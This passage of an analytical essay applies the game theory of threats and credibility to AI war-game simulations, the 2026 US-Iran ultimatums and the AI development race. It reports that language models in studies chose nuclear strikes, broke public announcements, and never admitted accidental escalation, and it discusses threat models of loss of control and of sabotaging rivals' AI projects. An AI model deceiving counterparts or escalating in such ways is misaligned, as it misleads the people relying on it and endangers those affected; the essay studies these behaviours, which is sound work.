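The two other games between identical models weaken the claim. GPT-5.2 also found its copy highly credible, but that game lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear options on the first turn. Each model played itself only once, and Claude and GPT-5.2 played different scenarios, so these results are weak evidence about credibility in general. They are consistent with the simpler idea that the effect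 of being believed depends on whether the other side expects an attack or restraint.

### How far to trust the simulation

The simulation had only 21 games, and its rules fixed how long a bluff could count against a player. Each model received its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns. Actions that went far beyond the signal stayed in view for longer, losing about 15 percent of their weight each turn, but actions that fell short of it disappeared after five turns. The simulation therefore cannot show how long a bluff damages credibility, or whether a reputation gradually wears away.

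The accident rule has also drawn criticism. Once a side chose a nuclear-level option, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post, objects that accidents could only make an action more extreme. Accidents also produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars and ended both games before GPT-5.2 could respond, which is a sound objection to any claim that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The objection hardly affects the crying-wolf episode, because Gemini had predicted a conventional attack and GPT-5.2 had already chosen several nuclear strikes.

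When one side escalated by accident, only that side knew it was an accident. The prompts invited it to say so, but no model ever did, and rivals took the escalation as a sign of bad character. According to Mercer's theory, people explain an adversary's unwelcome behaviour in much the same way.

But that resemblance is weak evidence about people. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not about the humans who would run a real crisis. The models learned from texts that discuss threats and resolve at length but cover de-escalation and accepting defeat much less. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their more doubtful private discussions seldom reach the training data. When Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, it was probably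 repeating Schelling and Kahn, so its behaviour does little to confirm their theories.

Even among language models, the results may not generalize well. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all the games were in English and raises the possibility that the cultural associations of other languages would make models more restrained. All three models have since been superseded.

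### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have changed both the game and the models, so they extend these findings rather than replicate them. Threats were even less effective in *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game played by models including Gemini Flash 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Rivals accepted three of 59 ultimatums, refused 53 and ignored the other three. But accepting an ultimatum meant losing the match, so a model that could still win or draw had good reason to refuse even a credible threat.

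*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied announcements over ten rounds in groups of five. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The game closest to Chicken was the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice to help the group. GPT-5.2 broke about 10 percent of its announcements in the first round and more than 30 percent a few rounds later. Shi and colleagues think it was learning to let others volunteer, which would make these broken promises rather than failed threats. Their measure cannot distinguish the two, because it counts both players who promise to volunteer and don't, and players who say they won't volunteer and then do. Only 4.5 percent of the broken announcements followed a private plan to break them, so most were changes of mind.

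Repetition sometimes made announcements more honest. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 percent in the second. But when different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, which created payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The models saw every broken announcement and rated each other's trustworthiness after each round, yet the models earning less did not adjust enough to close the gap.

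A known last round affects newer models too, at least in games where players are tempted to stop cooperating. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) finds that a fixed end led to conflict in every observed game of a repeated security dilemma, in which each side may strike first out of fear. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal always scores higher in a single round, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6's earlier cooperation was a better guide to its last round, in which it still cooperated 57 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar experiments.

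Affonso also gives a reason not to assign one reputation to all of a developer's models. Cooperation among Google's models rose from 8 to 57 percent over successive generations. Among OpenAI's smaller models it fell from 50 to 1.5 percent, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. A rival that judged a new model by its predecessor's record could badly overestimate or underestimate how often it would cooperate.

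Larger samples are now practical. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) ran a bargaining game about Greenland 3,604 times with eight models. It covers only the early stages of a dispute, and no people played the same game for comparison. The paper suggests longer simulations to find out whether cooperation stabilizes or breaks down over time.

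## Repeated ultimatums in practice: the United States and Iran in 2026

Between March and December 2026, US President Donald Trump repeatedly threatened Iran with large attacks and usually called them off. The two governments and most of the issues stayed the same, so these threats resemble a repeated game more closely than most crises do. But the two sides kept fighting between ultimatums, which is easy to miss in a list of withdrawn threats.

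### Threats withdrawn and threats carried out

Trump carried out the first threat. In January he threatened war while his government negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and Gulf states. It also blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas.

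ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) counts seven later threats that Trump had withdrawn by 3 August. Lidman's *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran. But they keep happening* (2026) lists the strikes that followed many of the pauses. The table includes both.

| Date and demand | Deadline | What the United States did | What Iran did next |
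|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March: open the strait or lose power plants | 48 hours | Postponed the attack for five days | Denied that talks were under way and rejected a US peace plan |
| 26 March: the same | End of the five days | Postponed again, to 6 April | Rejected a 45-day truce and proposed its own plan |
| 7 April: give in, or "a whole civilization will die" | That evening | Agreed to a two-week ceasefire | Agreed to reopen the strait, then halted traffic over Israeli attacks in Lebanon |
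| 21 April: make a deal before the truce ends | 22 April | Extended the truce but kept a naval blockade; struck Iran in early May | Seized two cargo ships and later targeted US warships |
| 17 May: "get moving, FAST" | None at first | Called off an attack on 18 May; resumed strikes by 27 May | Negotiated without reaching a deal |
| 11 June: settle, or lose Kharg Island and its oil terminal | That night | Called off the attack five hours later | Signed an interim agreement on 17 June |
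| 10 July: declare the strait open and promise not to attack ships | 11 July | Bombed Iran for 13 days, then paused on 27 July | Fired at countries that host US troops |
| 31 July: negotiate seriously | Attack planned for 2 August | Cancelled it on 1 August | Denied having asked for a delay |
| 3 August: "last chance" to sign | None fixed | Held back at first; was trading limited strikes with Iran by early September | Attacked merchant ships |
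| 22 November: reach a deal | Start of 2027 | Stopped seeking a deal on 4 December but kept the blockade | Kept attacking tankers |

US officials described the July demand to Axios, and 100 Percent Fed Up's *President Trump Gives Iran A Saturday Deadline* (2026) relays the Axios report. Charles (2026) describes Trump's latest step in *Trump Declares He's Done Chasing a Deal With Iran*, an article on a conservative news site.

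The number of retreats depends on what counts as one. The National (2026) does not count the postponements of 26 March and 18 May but does count a paused plan to guide merchant ships through the strait. It also says that no attack followed Trump's warning on 1 April that he would bomb Iran "back to the Stone Age", although US strikes brought down a major bridge near Tehran the next day.

Counting unexecuted threats as retreats can also misclassify threats that worked. Iran agreed to reopen the strait in April and again in June, so ABC News's statement that the strategy hadn't worked by August is true only of a lasting settlement. In return, Iran got a halt to the bombing in April and an end to the blockade in June, so the threats may not have been decisive.

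Iran could also learn to believe some threats more than others. Limited strikes followed several of the pauses, but by August the United States had not carried out its threat to destroy the country's electricity system. An official in Tehran could reasonably have expected another strike on coastal defences while doubting the next threat of nationwide destruction.

Even with that doubt, a threat may not be safe to ignore. Suppose Iranian planners began with no idea how often such warnings are real and treated all seven withdrawals as equal evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating such chances, adds one to the number of threats carried out and two to the total. The chance that the next threat is real is then one in nine, or about 11 percent. A driver with the payoffs in the opening table should still swerve, because the threshold for swerving is 10 percent.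 Iran's best choice depended heavily on what it would lose by yielding.

### How Iran's conduct changed

Iran signed its most substantial agreement six days after Trump's sixth withdrawal. If each retreat had reduced his credibility, Iran should have conceded less and taken more risks as the withdrawals mounted. Before Trump withdrew the first ultimatum, Iran had already defied it by threatening to close the strait completely and to strike energy and desalination plants across the region. Trump had gone to war only three weeks earlier, so even a recent show of resolve had not made Iran comply.

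From August, Iran's conduct looks more like what Schelling feared. In the week to 5 October it attacked at least 12 tankers, the most in any week of the war. It rejected a Qatari peace plan on 28 October and an American counterproposal on 3 November, and demanded war reparations as well as an end to the blockade. Meanwhile, the immediate American demands had shrunk. In March, the United States reportedly wanted Iran to dismantle its nuclear facilities, abandon enrichment and give up its highly enriched uranium (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By August, Trump was asking for the strait first and "denuclearization" later.

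Trump's language suggests that his warnings were losing credibility as he repeated them. PolitiFact noted in the spring that he was pushing back deadlines while making stronger threats, and by August he was describing a cancelled plan as "the biggest attack since World War II". But his November threat was milder. The Yeshiva World's *IRAN ULTIMATUM* reports that he was only "leaning toward" new strikes. He was also withdrawing threats as he repeated them, so we can't separate the effect of repeating them from the effect of withdrawing them.

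Attacks on shipping in October and November do not show clearly whether rivals judge threats by present circumstances rather than by the threatener's record. On 8 October, Trump ruled out strikes before the midterm elections on 3 November. If Iran judged threats by present circumstances, it should have taken more risks before the vote than after it. Iran targeted at least 12 ships between 11 and 16 October, and attackers hit 17 tankers in the first 29 days of November, a slower pace. But the two counts cover different kinds of incident, and Iran had been attacking ships about as often just before Trump's promise.

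The blockade probably gave the United States more bargaining power than the ultimatums did. Trump's posts took almost no effort or money to send, whereas Iran made lifting the blockade a central demand. This fits the view that costly signals matter most, but the blockade would put pressure on Iran even if it revealed nothing about American resolve. According to the US military, it had stopped $25 billion of Iranian oil exports by mid-October. The Republican defeat in November is poor evidence of an audience cost, since polls suggest that the economy and the war itself caused it, rather than broken threats.

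Neither side had made commitments as binding as throwing away a steering wheel. Trump left himself a way out of each ultimatum, and Iran kept negotiating through intermediaries. Large-scale fighting resumed in July after Iran attacked commercial ships. Iran may have stopped taking American warnings seriously, as in the simulated crisis where a threat was discounted before a strike, but no direct evidence shows that this is why it attacked.

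### Pauses as promises

Each time Trump called off an attack, he gave a kind of assurance that did not hold for long. The "indefinite" ceasefire of April lasted about two weeks before US forces struck again. The pause of 18 May lasted nine days at most, and on its second day Trump gave Iran "two or three days" to agree, according to RFE/RL (2026). When he signed the June agreement, he said that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them". He later promised to wait until after the midterms, but US forces carried out what an official called defensive strikes on 2 November.

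Iran also broke these arrangements, attacking US warships before the May strikes and merchant ships before the July strikes. But it had reason to doubt that concessions would bring safety, because it had seen pauses end in US strikes and especially because the war itself began during negotiations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's foreign ministry said that one round of US strikes had made the April ceasefire "meaningless". Iran's public statements about American threats include no complaint as clear as this one about American assurances. If Iran believed Trump would attack whatever it did, more credible threats would not have helped him.

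### What Iranian officials may have believed

The National reports that in March Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, accused Trump of using "fake news" to manipulate oil and financial markets. He was disputing Trump's account of the talks, but his accusation does not show whether he expected an attack. After Trump cancelled the August strikes, Iran's defence minister said that the country was "neither surprised nor passive" and remained alert. His statement suggests that Iran had come to expect cancellations but did not rely on them. Both statements were public, however, and a government has reason to sound calm even when it is frightened.

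Commentators have been more confident. Associated Press' *Iran déjà vu* (2026) says Iran bet that it could outlast Trump because it believed it could tolerate more pain. Margalit's *מומחית לתורת המשחקים* ("Game theory expert"), a November column in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, suggests that Iranians have worked out how Trump thinks and that his threats may backfire. In July, an American official had made nearly the opposite claim, telling Axios that Iran had in effect admitted making a mistake. Any of these accounts may be right, but none is direct evidence of what Iran's leaders said to each other.

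Iran's refusal to yield to Trump's threats is weak evidence that it thought he was bluffing, because a government may reject an ultimatum that it fully believes. Iran may have been willing to accept the damage. It endured more than five weeks of bombing in the spring and another 13 days in July without accepting the main American demands.

### Other reasons for holding back

A shortage of munitions may explain some of the withdrawals. Interceptors are a more plausible constraint than bombs, especially later in the war, because any large attack would invite retaliation. US forces had used about 65 percent of their Patriot interceptors by July, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) reports a Pentagon assessment that the war had depleted strategic inventories. A lack of bombs can hardly explain the first postponement, since US forces were bombing Iran heavily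 at the time.

The midterm elections help to explain Trump's restraint in October, but less so in March. In August he gave another reason, saying that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had urged him to wait. They had good reason to fear Iranian retaliation. Three days before the first ultimatum, Iran had answered an Israeli strike on its largest gas field by attacking the world's biggest liquefied natural gas plant, in Qatar, which made its threat to hit more of the region's infrastructure credible. The Gulf states' appeals explain the later withdrawals better than Trump's restraint in March, since several of these states had reportedly pressed him late that month to continue the war.

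Iran also had an easier task, because it was trying to deter one further step, while Trump was trying to compel Iran to give something up. Trump's ultimatums may have failed partly because Iran's threats deterred that step.

Trump's allies offered a more personal explanation for his return to war in July, claiming that a grudge influenced his decisions (Datoc and Quarshie, 2026, *How an Iranian ‘kill list’ reshaped Trump’s approach to war*). If they are right, Iran could learn less from the July strikes about how the United States would respond to a different provocation or under another president.

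### The red line in Syria

President Barack Obama's warning to Syria is the best-known American example of an unenforced threat. In 2012, in remarks quoted by TribLive, Obama called the movement or use of "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" a red line that would change his calculations. In August 2013, a sarin attack in Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people, and Obama did not use force. Critics have said ever since that failing to enforce the threat damaged American credibility.

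A January 2026 article by Ahmad Sharawi of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies urged Trump to enforce his own red line against Iran. As Shapiro (2026) describes it, the article argued that Obama's failure to enforce his red line in Syria had shattered American credibility and emboldened Russia and Iran. Shapiro's *America's Samurai Myth*, written partly in response, disagrees. It argues that Obama's decision not to strike led to a negotiated agreement that destroyed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, so the threat brought a substantial concession without a war. It also argues that Trump's later strikes on Syria achieved nothing.

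The best reply to Shapiro is that a good result in Syria does not rule out harm elsewhere. Officials in Moscow or Tehran could have concluded that Obama wanted to avoid fighting, even if they thought the chemical weapons agreement was a success. The agreement was also incomplete, since another chemical attack preceded Trump's strikes. But showing that the red line caused later Russian or Iranian aggression would take evidence that officials in those countries had Syria in mind when they made their decisions.

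Trump enforced his threat, as Sharawi recommended. Three weeks later, Iran answered his next ultimatum with a threat of its own. This counts against the idea that enforcing one red line makes an opponent obey the next demand, although Iran might have been even bolder if Trump had backed down in January.

### Seven withdrawals in one war

Iran made agreements after several of Trump's retreats, so a retreat does not end all bargaining. The sequence also shows that carrying out a threat does not guarantee that the next one will work. We can't tell from it whether the retreats gradually weakened Trump's threats, because US munitions were running down and his domestic position was worsening over the same months.

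The seven withdrawals are also not independent tests, because they involved the same president, the same adversary and much the same dispute, and each one affected the next. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could compare many disputes, but nobody can observe this war without the ultimatums. Records of Iranian deliberations could show whether officials cited the earlier withdrawals when they decided how to respond. Press had such records for the Berlin crises, but was writing four decades after they ended.

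## Whether AI developers and states are playing Chicken

Chicken was a reasonable model of the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz because each government wanted the other to give way and both had reason to fear an all-out war. It less clearly describes the competition to build advanced AI. Developers racing each other may instead be in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, and an announcement that makes a rival yield in Chicken can make that rival speed up in a Stag Hunt.

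### Holding back alone or racing together

Suppose two developers can each race or hold back. In all three games, both are better off if both hold back than if both race. They are playing Chicken if a developer should hold back when its rival is certain to race, because holding back alone is less bad for it than racing together. In the other two games, it should race too.

The next three tables use the same payoffs. A developer gets 10 for building a powerful AI first, −10 if its rival does, −90 if the AI causes a disaster, and 0 if nobody builds it. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 percent, whether one developer races or both do. A developer that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5.

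| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −4.5, although both would get 0 if neither raced.

If the risk is 20 percent instead, the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
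| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Neither developer now wants to race if the other holds back, but each still prefers to race if the other does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and settle for a hare if they don't trust each other.

Now suppose the risk is 5 percent with one racer but 20 percent with two, because competition makes both skip safety work.

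| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −18, −18 |

This game is Chicken because each developer would like to race alone, but if its rival is certain to race, it loses 14 by holding back and 18 by racing.

The Prisoner's Dilemma turns into a Stag Hunt when the racers believe the risk of disaster is above 10 percent, as long as one racer is as dangerous as two. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same threshold for any disaster that is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the disaster were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1 percent. A commenter on the post points out that a decision-maker who expects to escape death from ageing may value winning very highly. If winning were as good as the disaster is bad, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

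That model does not produce a game of Chicken at any level of risk. A developer that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning and is no safer, because its rival's AI is just as likely to cause a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A catastrophe would hit both firms whoever caused it, so it does not affect a firm's choice between moving first and letting its rival move first. Firms may therefore deploy a system even if they expect it to do more harm than good.

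The race is a game of Chicken only if the second racer adds a lot of danger. If one racer creates a 5 percent risk, two must create a risk of more than about 16 percent. Two independent projects with a 5 percent risk each would have a combined risk of just under 10 percent, so the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The threshold also depends on how much each developer dreads losing to the other. If a developer lost 2 instead of 10 when its rival won, the threshold would fall to about 11 percent.

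The games also predict different responses to a rival that speeds up. A developer in Chicken should slow down, one in a Stag Hunt should speed up too, and one in a Prisoner's Dilemma should already be racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which fits the Stag Hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar classification. They argue that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to race usually assume, then a race is also likely to end in war or loss of control, so the countries face a problem of trust. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the United States and China are not in a race and that one would not be worth running. If they are right, the prize of 10 in the tables is too large, and holding back is easier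 than any of these models implies.

### What the race models add

The tables treat safety as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

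Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams with enmity *e* chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. The next table shows how information changes the risk for two teams.

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
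|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as it can without losing its lead, so a small lead leaves little room for caution. Between bitter rivals, a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

This isn't Chicken either, because only the winner's safety matters. Nor is the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerated. A country that develops normally while the other accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if (0.5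 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and otherwise much like a Stag Hunt. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *c* is below 2.4. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one, which is the assumption that Chicken requires.

In the repeated version of the game, development continues until AGI arrives, and each round brings some ordinary returns from AI. Suppose *c* is 1, the other figures stay the same, and countries stick to whichever speed they choose. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint lasts only if it yields at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating against a restrained rival. At 50 percent, it has to yield at least 1.4 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. The threat of switching to permanent racing can help if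 a country can detect its rival's acceleration.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a state would pause even if its rival raced. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, and a state that pauses to improve safety can still win. For a winner-takes-all contest between equals, with little uncertainty about who will win, its formulas imply that each state will join a mutual pause if disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state will pause alone only if disaster is at least 8.9 times as bad, so between those figures the states are in a Stag Hunt.

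An unequal contest can end as Chicken does, with one side racing and the other pausing. Suppose the leading state would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses even if the weaker state races, and the weaker state races even if the leader pauses. Unlike in Chicken, this is the only equilibrium, so neither state needs to prove its resolve. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing public statements, polls and new AI safety institutes. That evidence shows concern, but it doesn't show that a government would pause while a rival races.

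*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of it. If the risk during that time is constant, the firms' behavior depends on how it compares with two thresholds, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* is the speed of safety research relative to the firms' top speed. If *α* is 40 percent a year, *β* is 20 percent and *g* is one half, the thresholds are 10 and 20 percent a year. Below 10 percent, the firms race. Between 10 and 20 percent, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, as in a Stag Hunt. Above 20 percent, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always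 races. Chicken requires this too, but it also requires that a firm be tempted to race while its rival holds back, and at that level of risk neither firm is.

Firms often have stronger AI internally than the public can see, so one that secretly resumes racing can build a lead before its rival responds. With these figures and a discount rate of 25 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with a response delay of up to about eight months if the risk is 11 percent a year, and about four years if it is 15 percent. Openness helps here because it lets a firm respond to a broken promise. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it uses information mainly to judge how cautious it can be without giving up too much of its chance of winning.

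*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race with human players. In exploratory analyses, players' past interactions and their position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, but their general attitude to risk did not predict it. Players who were behind were drawn to unsafe choices as a way to catch up, although a high private risk made people more careful. This suggests that a rival's lead may make a player more reckless, whereas the theory of Chicken would predict that the player backs down.

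### What an announcement tells a rival

A signals resolve by announcing, "We will build it whatever others do." In the Chicken table above, B should hold back if A is more than 56 percent likely to race, so A wins the contest if B believes the announcement. In the Stag Hunt table, B should hold back only if A is *less* than 56 percent likely to race, so the same believable announcement prevents a possible truce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the announcement changes nothing, because B races anyway.

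The chain-store results apply to a developer's announcement that it will race only if others doubt that it would. Most developers make money by building AI, so they sacrifice little by carrying on, and doing so reveals little about what they would do if the danger became obvious. Investment in data centres is better evidence because, like mobilising troops, it costs money and also strengthens whoever does it.

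A company's promise to pause if its AI becomes dangerous is an assurance, and the results on imperfect monitoring apply to it best. Many small breaches could reveal that the company isn't keeping its word, even if no single breach is ever proven, and the company will be more tempted to resume development if its competitors pause too. The chain-store model, in which one retreat destroys a reputation, fits less well because outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company has reached the point at which it promised to stop.

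In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Support for a joint slowdown does not reveal which game the speakers think they are in. Players in a Stag Hunt would want an agreement to slow down, but so would players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who planned to break it, since each gains when the others slow down.

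A developer that says it is far ahead may be trying to discourage rivals, reassure the public that it has time to be careful, or sell subscriptions or shares. Jervis's distinction helps explain why this claim loses credibility if every developer makes it, unless outsiders can test the models themselves. A credible claim can also lead rivals to take more risks, as people in the race experiment did when they fell behind.

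### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States can deter one another as well as race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that they deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state threatens its rivals' survival if it seems about to control a superintelligence or is about to lose control of one, and in either case its rivals have a reason to disable the project.

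The proposed steps begin with spying and secret interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. They escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could hardly protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies or hackers could still get in. They therefore think MAIM already exists and governments need only recognise and stabilise it.

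This standoff is closer to Chicken than the race itself is. One state can continue its project or stop, and the other can tolerate the project or attack it. If neither gives way, they may end up at war. But if the threatened state would prefer war to being dominated, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, it has no reason to give way and its threat is credible. The outcome then depends on whether the state running the project believes the threat, and on whether both sides can recognise a bid for dominance.

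When a state's red lines are unclear, a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response on their own. Suppose a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and retaliation for sabotaging the rival's project would do it 20. If the project advances in ten steps that each do a tenth of the harm, stopping any one of them prevents only 10 units, which is less than the harm from retaliation. The state should still act if it expects the remaining steps to follow, but the rival can always say that the current step is the last. Schelling described the same tactic in a child who is told to stay out of the water and wades in a little at a time.

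Repetition makes the problem worse. A state that tolerates several new models because each seems manageable builds a record of backing down. But it will be most willing to attack when the next model might be decisive and there may be no later round. Its rival could then dismiss the only threat the state would carry out, as Gemini did in the simulated crisis with GPT-5.2. The rival could avoid this mistake by judging the threat by the current stakes, as Press thinks leaders do, but only if both sides knew how close the project was to success.

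Hidden progress makes that difficult. Suppose 10 of a rival's 100 large data centres contain dangerous projects, and intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of the dangerous centres and 10 percent of the harmless ones. They will flag eight dangerous centres and nine harmless ones. If a state attacks all 17, most of its targets will be harmless and its rival will learn that restraint does not protect it, but if the state ignores the alarms, it will look as though it is bluffing.

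Secret sabotage is also a poor signal of resolve, because a victim that blames a software fault learns nothing about its attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A developer or state could also mistake a real fault for sabotage and retaliate. An open attack can signal resolve, but it makes retaliation more likely.

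Critics doubt that the nuclear analogy holds. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that in a winner-takes-all race, the fear of being second gives each side a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation, and that if secret methods stopped working, states would have only missile threats left. Repeated sabotage strengthens this objection, because each discovered attack shows the victim what to fix. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that threatened sabotage may be the default, but says that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to disrupt it. Its precedents include cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. Those attacks were aimed at delaying weaker states, so they provide little evidence about deterring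 an equal, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

Hendrycks and colleagues have answers to several of these worries. They want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, to put data centres far from cities and to develop more cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. A state would have a reason to admit inspectors if refusing meant risking sabotage. Inspections would help most with hidden progress. They would also assure states that ordinary AI services are safe from attack, which a deterrent threat requires. However, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, and a stable system of threatened sabotage needs much the same verification.

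### Making restraint believable

A leading state could also try to remove its rivals' reason to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage over them. The United States could keep this promise without slowing its AI development, because the promise restricts only how it uses AI. Patell and Guest note that researchers differ widely on how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely.

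A state's promise to show restraint after gaining overwhelming power is unusually hard to believe for two reasons. The state may no longer care about penalties that restrain it today, and its government's aims may change, either through an election or because power tempts its leaders. A long record of restraint among equals is weak evidence of how a state would behave without any equals.

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government has more to gain from looking peaceful than a restrained one does. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States 20 worse off, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 120. The aggressive government would therefore be willing to match any gesture the restrained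 one would make. In Fearon's account of resolve, by contrast, a suitable sunk cost deters the bluffer.

Tying hands can work in principle, because the penalty applies only if the government breaks its promise. In this example the penalty would have to be at least 100. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it, so rivals would be safe without learning which kind they faced. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited from breaking it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a dominant state. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which audience costs made assurances more credible, but it doesn't show that the penalty could outweigh the benefit of world domination.

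Patell and Guest see more promise in giving up something of value. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. The chips would have to remain valuable to the United States even if it became much richer, and a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might seize them by force. A more complete guarantee would be AI that cannot help to attack other countries. Developers don't know how to build this reliably, and rivals would have to be sure there was no secret second system. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining weaker measures, such as instructing AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Even these can backfire, since a new rule about AI weapons may lead other countries to think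 such weapons are close.

Uncertainty makes it easier to reassure a rival. Suppose the rival rates the harm from domination at 100 and the harm from preventive war at 20, so it attacks only if it thinks domination is more than 20 percent likely. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold off only if it puts the chance of misuse at 20 percent or less. If it thinks the United States has only a 25 percent chance of gaining that advantage, it can tolerate an 80 percent chance of misuse. Modest assurances may then be enough, but they would become less effective as the advantage came closer.

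### Public positions in late 2026

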